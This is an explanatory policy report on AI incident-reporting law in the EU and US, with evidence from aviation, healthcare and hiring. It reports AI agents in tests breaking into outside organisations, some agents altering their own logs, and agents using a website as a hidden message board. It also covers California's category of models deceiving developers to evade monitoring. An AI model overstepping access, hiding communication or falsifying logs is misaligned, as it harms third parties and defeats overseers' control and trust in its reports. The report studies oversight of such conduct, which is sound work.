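Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

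The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so on paper the duty to report began in August 2026. But it does postpone the test that decides which systems are high-risk. Until that test applies, a developer can argue that no system is legally high-risk, so there is nothing to report. This is probably the better reading, though the text does not say so explicitly.

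Some products could avoid the duty for longer. If a company put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 would be covered from the start.

The law also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office will now usually also supervise a system built by the same company as its underlying model. If OpenAI sold a high-risk hiring agent based on its own model, it would probably report to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

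### The unfinished guidelines

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It released a draft that September, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), but had not published the final version by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The draft matters most for hiring. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it requires reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, and gives discriminatory recruitment AI as an example. A developer would therefore not have to report a single unfair rejection, but might have to report a pattern of thousands. It would have to notice the pattern first, which may not be possible if each employer keeps its own results.

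*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system causes a single event. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. If two companies' trading agents did something similar, each developer could say its own product had worked properly.

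They also criticise the lack of a route for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. These partly answer the criticism, but they do not require the Office to treat a complaint as an incident report.

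### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

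The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets precise deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The first report is due within 2, 10 or 15 days, as in Article 73, or within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three places where the Code requires companies to consider near misses, for example when deciding whether to reassess their safety framework. However, companies do not have to report near misses to the AI Office.

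### The dispute over OpenAI's report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the break-in arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. Herbosch considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

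Lawyers have also questioned whether the Act covers tests at all, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That exemption is a poor fit for a model that the company also plans to sell. Another exemption, for testing before a model goes on the market, fits better, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended to keep its agents in an isolated environment, but they attacked a real company. The Act's text does not settle whether the intended isolation or the actual attack matters more.

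OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May 2026. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this. Outside security researchers made the incident public in September and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that claim.

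Euractiv writes that OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board, but Hennis writes that OpenAI did report it. Euractiv is probably right, since its article is later and its reporter was in contact with the Commission. Outsiders cannot check because the incident reports are not public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office considered these insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

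The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With an effective reporting system, the Commission would already have known most of the answer to the first question. Under Article 55, the developer first decides which incidents are serious, so the AI Office may not learn of incidents that a company wrongly leaves out. The inquiry could lead to evaluations of the models, fines or removal from the EU market.

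### State laws in the US

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report break-ins by their agents, according to Fischer and Presta. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, and then only because The Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord, which is not a law, committing them to controls and audits.

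California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
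- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

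Only the fourth kind covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, and it comes closest to fitting the Hugging Face incident. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But it would be hard to show that these small alterations materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in by an AI agent has clearly met California's threshold.

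New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours for reporting. An earlier version of the New York law tied safety incidents to an even higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. From early 2027, a company that must report the same event in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. The new laws will therefore speed up reporting but hardly increase the number of reportable events.

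### Rules for financial firms

Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers the technical systems of exchanges, clearing agencies and large trading venues. These organisations must tell the SEC immediately about a significant disruption, an intrusion or a failure to comply with market rules, and follow up in writing within 24 hours. They can report minor disruptions and intrusions quarterly.

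This regulation does not cover most brokers. If a broker's program flooded the market with orders, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, an exchange would have to report only if its own systems had also failed. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required most financial firms to report major incidents involving their computer systems. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two other thresholds, such as more than two hours of downtime or more than €100,000 in costs. A harmful intrusion into a critical service can be major without passing those thresholds. After the first notice, the firm must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one about a month later.

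Suppose a German broker's AI agent places thousands of wrong orders, and the broker shuts down its order system for three hours and loses €2 million. The broker would probably have to report the shutdown under DORA, because the downtime and the loss both pass the reporting thresholds. If the agent lost the same amount through bad trades while every system kept running, the broker could argue that this was a trading loss, not a computer incident. DORA therefore covers system failures caused by agents better than it covers losses from an agent's poor use of a working system.

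### Hiring laws

Laws on hiring software mostly require employers to test their tools or tell applicants about them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require the employer to report an incident if the tool turns out to discriminate.

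The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age. A tool that advanced 40% of applicants under 40 and 10% of older ones could still get perfect scores if it selected men and women, and all racial and ethnic groups, at equal rates. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege age discrimination, so this audit would not have tested their main claim.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. These records could help an applicant prove discrimination, but outsiders see them only if someone sues or files a complaint.

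### Four events under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to four hypothetical events. The products in the first three do not run on one of the most capable general-purpose models. The agent in the fourth belongs to a leading AI company and reads no personal data.

| Event | EU rules now | EU rules still to come | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refill agent renews the wrong dose and the patient goes to hospital | If the agent is a medical device, its manufacturer reports within 10 or 15 days. Otherwise, no report | No additional report of the injury | If the agent is a medical device, its manufacturer reports to the FDA within 30 days. Otherwise, no general duty |
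| A customer's trading agent empties the account | None, unless the broker has a major computer incident | None, because trading is not on the high-risk list | None |
| A screening tool rejects thousands of older applicants | None | The developer reports within 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread, from December 2027 | None under the New York City, Illinois or California rules above |
| An agent breaks into a health agency's website | The developer reports to the AI Office if the break-in is a serious incident, which is disputed | No change planned under Article 55 | None, unless the event meets California's definition |

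In the refill case, Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes a reporting duty, which partly fills the gap for agents that are not medical devices. A company selling a similar agent elsewhere without such an agreement might have no one to notify.

The trading case produces no incident report under any of these rules, even if the customer loses $250,000. From the broker's point of view, its platform worked and an authorised agent placed the orders. US brokers must send their industry regulator, FINRA, quarterly statistics on written complaints, so the loss might appear there if the customer complained, but it would be hard to identify as an AI failure.

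Article 55 could fill some of these gaps for products that run on one of the most capable models. If a screening tool built on such a model discriminated against applicants, the model's developer might already have to report it in the EU, because the developer must keep track of serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. But the developer would have to know about the harm, and it may see only the text that the tool sends to its model, not who gets the job.

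The health agency may have its own duty to report the break-in under cybersecurity law, and under privacy law if the agent reached personal data. But it can't report a break-in it doesn't know about, and the Australian agency learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI's late email.

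## The case for mandatory reporting and the objections

If a customer's trading agent empties an account, or a screening tool rejects thousands of older applicants, current law usually requires no incident report. Several researchers and policy groups want governments to require companies to report more of the harm AI causes. Critics expect that reporting would be expensive and lead to lawsuits, and that regulators would learn little from it. Aviation and healthcare have used both voluntary and mandatory reporting for decades, so their experience is a good test of both views.

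### The argument for a duty to report

Some harms appear only after release. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that general-purpose models can behave unpredictably in real settings, and that companies adapting a model for their own product may accidentally weaken its safety features. A developer could test a prescription agent on thousands of invented patients and still miss errors that arise when a pharmacy's software lists doses in a different unit.

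Companies that discover harms from AI agents gain little by disclosing them. A hospital that reports a wrong dose risks a lawsuit and bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to other hospitals, which can avoid the same mistake.

A single hospital also rarely sees enough cases to notice a pattern. Suppose an agent makes the same dangerous error once in every 20,000 renewals, and 50 clinics each use it for 4,000 renewals a year. Each clinic would see the error about once every five years and might think it was a fluke. Someone who received reports from all 50 clinics would see about ten cases a year.

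Supporters conclude that the law should require reports to a central body. This conclusion is the easiest part of their argument to dispute, because clinics might report voluntarily if the law protected them, or the developer could collect reports from its customers. In a European poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Companies therefore already hear most of the complaints a regulator would need, but they might not pass on the serious ones without a legal duty.

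### The main proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report harms they had experienced or seen. One authority would set minimum requirements for every sector, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

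Other proposals would require less reporting. The Future Society, a nonprofit, described one to Bloomberg Government, and *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes an entirely voluntary system.

| Proposal | Compulsory reports | Voluntary reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents that the law would define | Other incidents, and reports from the public | An independent body, such as a government agency |
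| Gailmard and colleagues | At first, a few severe types of event, mainly from AI developers | Less severe events, and reports from businesses and people that use the models | Existing regulators where possible |
| The Future Society | Deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials | Near misses and operational failures | A national database |
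| Croxton and colleagues | None | All | A hub at a federal agency that does not enforce rules |

The Future Society's list would not cover the emptied trading account or the biased screening tool. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase have since argued for mandatory reporting of all incidents, however minor, and of near misses. Dixon and Frase's proposal would cover both cases.

A reporting duty that falls mainly on developers would also work poorly in healthcare and hiring, because a developer may never learn of an injury or an unfair rejection. The FDA's device rules, which also require hospitals to report, are a better model.

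In a 2025 paper for CSET, Dixon and Frase listed the components of a compulsory report: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues turned similar ideas into a template that a reporter can fill in gradually. An initial report describes what the system did, and follow-up reports with the same identification number add the causes. The reporter marks dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown, so uncertainty does not justify delaying a report. The template records how many people the incident affected but not how often people used the system, so it would not supply the denominator for an error rate.

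*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares such systems on seven dimensions:

- the policy goal
- who sends and receives reports
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights
- whether reports cover hazards, near misses or actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

The first choice is whether a reporting system should help people learn from failures or hold companies accountable for them, and it affects most of the other choices. Few systems do both well. A nurse may not report a wrong dose if her report could lead to a fine for her hospital. The paper therefore suggests that a government with both aims may need two separate systems.

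### Confidential reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known voluntary system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some revealed hazards that no other source had identified.

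The Federal Railroad Administration copied this model, again with NASA in charge. Only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted operator are not enough to make companies take part. Pilots have a strong personal reason to report their mistakes, because doing so may save them from a suspended licence. An AI company would have no comparable reason unless the law created one. AI companies also compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models.

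ASRS supplements compulsory reporting. Airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions, so the worst events are already on record. Aviation reporting can also be nearly complete for some events. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. But a bird strike is hard to miss, unlike an allergy that an AI scribe leaves out of a note.

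### Compulsory reporting in hospitals

Dixon and Frase compare two reporting systems that covered hospitals in New York. From 1998 to 2003, the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received reports of 176 events in the state. The ratio of 63 to 1 may exaggerate the effect of mandatory reporting, because the voluntary system was intended only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the state's list of reportable events may have been broader.

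Another argument for mandatory reporting comes from crashes involving automated driving. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. It then ordered companies to report such crashes, and recorded 522 in less than two years. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to the order, because the first figure counts investigations rather than reports, and more cars probably had these systems by then.

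A stricter test is to look for harm directly and then check whether anyone reported it. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this for 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. A quarter of Medicare patients had suffered harm during their stay, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). HHS OIG then asked the hospitals what they had recorded, and 154 of them answered questions about 266 harm events. Hospital surveillance systems missed more than half of patient harm events, and hospitals reported few of the events they did capture to CMS and states, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

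| Events | Number |
|---|---|
| Harm events that the hospitals answered questions about | 266 |
| Events that the hospitals' own systems had captured | 94 |
| Captured events that a hospital had to report to federal or state authorities | 15 |
| Events that hospitals reported under those rules | 5 |
| Other captured events that hospitals reported voluntarily | 7 of 79 |

Hospitals reported a third of the captured events they were required to report, but only 9% of the others. This suggests that the duty had some effect, although the numbers are small and the reportable events were probably more serious. Still, hospitals failed to report ten of the 15 events covered by the requirement.

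The duty to report also had no effect on harm that nobody had recorded. Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals captured 14% of harm to patients discharged in October 2008, compared with 35% in the later sample. The increase may be partly because the later review also counted harm captured by other monitoring systems.

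A reporting law for AI would therefore need a similar check on a random sample of decisions, because without one a regulator couldn't tell a safe company from one that overlooks its mistakes.

Reports also achieve little unless someone acts on them. Of the 48 captured events about which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Dixon and Frase credit data from New York's mandatory reporting with reducing operations on the wrong patient or wrong part of the body from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

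Data breaches provide better evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study of laws that require companies to report breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because they discouraged unsafe practices.

### Fear of lawsuits

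Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reports could expose companies to litigation. Fear of litigation discourages reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that a company has evidence it acted reasonably if it learns from reported incidents and makes improvements. But this helps only if the company fixed the problem. If it reported a wrong dose in March and the same error injured a patient in June, the March report would help the patient's lawyer.

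Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would protect companies from penalties if they reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. This would protect them from fines but not necessarily from patients' claims. A law could also keep the report out of court while leaving the activity log and medical records available. The patient would then have the same evidence as without the reporting system, and the company would have less reason to stay silent. The law would also have to require companies to keep logs, because firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately document less.

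### Volume and thresholds

Thierer also warns that a sweeping duty could produce a lot of information of little use. Serious cases can get lost among trivial ones, so Gailmard and colleagues would start with a few severe types of event and expand the list later. A short list could miss harms that look minor individually but are severe in total.

Companies could report minor failures as quarterly totals, as US stock exchanges may already do for small disruptions. If 300 hospitals each found 40 minor errors by an AI scribe in a quarter, the regulator would receive 300 short summaries instead of 12,000 reports. It could then ask for details about any product whose error rate had jumped.

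Whatever the threshold for reporting, companies are tempted to argue that an event falls just below it. When US rules on reporting car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that problems were defects or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches.

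A reporting rule that covers cases where "the agent ordered more than twice the prescribed dose" leaves less room for argument than one that covers "a serious malfunction". Precise rules can miss new kinds of failure, though, so regulators need the power to update them. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new types of sensitive data.

### Costs for small firms and government

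A five-doctor clinic has less time for paperwork than a national hospital chain. Croxton and colleagues would require as little information as possible, and Gailmard and colleagues suggest lighter duties for organisations with less expertise or less access to a model's outputs. A clinic could describe what happened to the patient and leave the technical details to the developer. But finding errors costs more than filling in a form, so small firms would probably still miss more errors than large ones.

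Duplicate rules add to the cost of reporting. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single point of contact would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of events as different as pollution and railway accidents and forwards them to the right agencies.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their voluntary hub would cost the government $10–25 million a year. A compulsory US programme for cyber incidents received $73.9 million in 2024. A compulsory AI system would probably cost more than the hub, because someone would have to write the rules and check that companies followed them.

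### Private data in logs

An agent's log may contain a patient's diagnosis or a customer's account number. Removing names doesn't always protect people, because the remaining details may still identify them. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data protects privacy but can make an incident harder to reconstruct.

Privacy is a good reason not to send every log to a central database, but a weaker objection to reporting itself. An initial report that an agent renewed the wrong dose of a blood thinner doesn't have to name the patient. As Ezell and colleagues suggest, the hospital and developer could keep the full records until an investigator asks for them.

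### Whether existing regulators are enough

The FDA already handles dangerous medical devices, and other agencies cover road vehicles and unfair business practices. Gailmard and colleagues would send AI reports through these existing systems where possible, which would save money and use the regulators' expertise. Dixon and Frase object that separate regulators would leave gaps and produce data that nobody can combine. Many US states, for example, based their hospital reporting rules on the same list of serious events but changed it in different ways, so researchers struggle to build a national picture.

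AI scribes and retail trading agents mostly fall outside current reporting rules, which supports this objection. A fault in one general-purpose model could also cause a wrong dose in a hospital and a wrong payment in a bank, and the two regulators might not learn of each other's cases.

The two proposals are compatible. Existing regulators could receive reports about their own sectors on a common form, and one agency could take reports that no existing regulator covers and look for failures that recur across sectors.

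### Reports to a regulator and publication

A regulator can use confidential details to investigate a failure and warn other users. Publishing incident reports could also let hospitals compare products before buying them and help researchers find patterns that officials had overlooked. One partnership of academics and regulators identified dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had not detected.

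Publication can also protect careful companies. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, even the most responsible company gets the blame for harm caused by the least responsible one.

However, publishing raw counts could make a safer product look more dangerous. Suppose two AI scribes each write a million notes. The first makes 50 serious errors and its developer reports 40, while the second makes 100 and its developer reports 5. The first would look eight times as dangerous as the second, despite making half as many serious errors. Immediate publication could also reveal a security weakness to attackers before the developer had fixed it.

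The case for reporting incidents to a regulator is therefore stronger than the case for publishing every report at once. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed allow some public access, but the amount varies. For example, the FDA publishes reports on drugs, while ASRS releases only anonymised reports.

Croxton and colleagues would also give the public less detail than the government receives. A reasonable compromise would be to wait until the developer has fixed any security weakness, then publish the product's name and version, the type of failure and the number of uses. Secrecy should not be permanent, because product manufacturers have used confidential settlements to hide defects from later customers.

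### What near misses add

Regulators that wait for serious harm learn slowly because it is rare. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Near misses also help show which part of a system is failing. Suppose an agent orders 30 tenfold overdoses a year and pharmacists catch 29 of them. The next year the pharmacy cuts its staff, and the agent again makes 30 errors but the pharmacists catch only 24. A regulator who hears only about harm would see cases rise from one to six and might blame the agent. If near misses were reported too, the regulator would see that the agent was no worse and that the human check had weakened.

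Most near-miss systems are voluntary, and safety researchers generally agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Compulsory reporting would be hard to enforce, because when a pharmacist corrects a dose in time, no patient is injured and nobody has a reason to ask questions. But some reporting could be automated. Dixon and Frase suggest giving AI systems an equivalent of aircraft flight recorders. For instance, a prescribing agent's software could record every order that a pharmacist cancels or changes, and the hospital could report the total.

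### Why discrimination may need audits

Incident reporting works badly for biased hiring software because rejected applicants rarely recognise the bias, and a single employer may have too few applicants to notice it.

Suppose 200 employers use the same screening tool, and each has 50 younger and 50 older applicants. The tool advances 20% of the younger applicants and 15% of the older ones. At a typical employer, about ten younger and seven or eight older applicants would advance, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across all 200 employers, the totals would be about 2,000 younger and 1,500 older applicants. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, and the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, is below the four-fifths threshold, but no individual employer would have had an incident to report.

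Many reporting proposals leave out harms such as bias. Dixon and Frase criticised a US advisory committee for focusing on tangible harm and so excluding bias. Gailmard and colleagues accept that their narrow starting list could draw resources towards more speculative harms, but they say this does not make bias less important.

A regular audit could find the gap by combining results from many employers. The auditor would need applicants' ages, or a good estimate, and results for each employer as well as the total. Tests with matched résumés could then help show whether the tool caused the difference. The law would also have to specify what to measure, since New York City's mandatory audits cover sex and race but not age.

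Mandatory reporting could be combined with audits. The law could require vendors to tell the regulator whenever an audit finds a disparity above a set size, so that bias would be reported even when no applicant could see it. A complaint could also prompt an early audit. One applicant exposed iTutorGroup's age rule with only two applications, but an audit would have been a better way to find out how many others the software had rejected.
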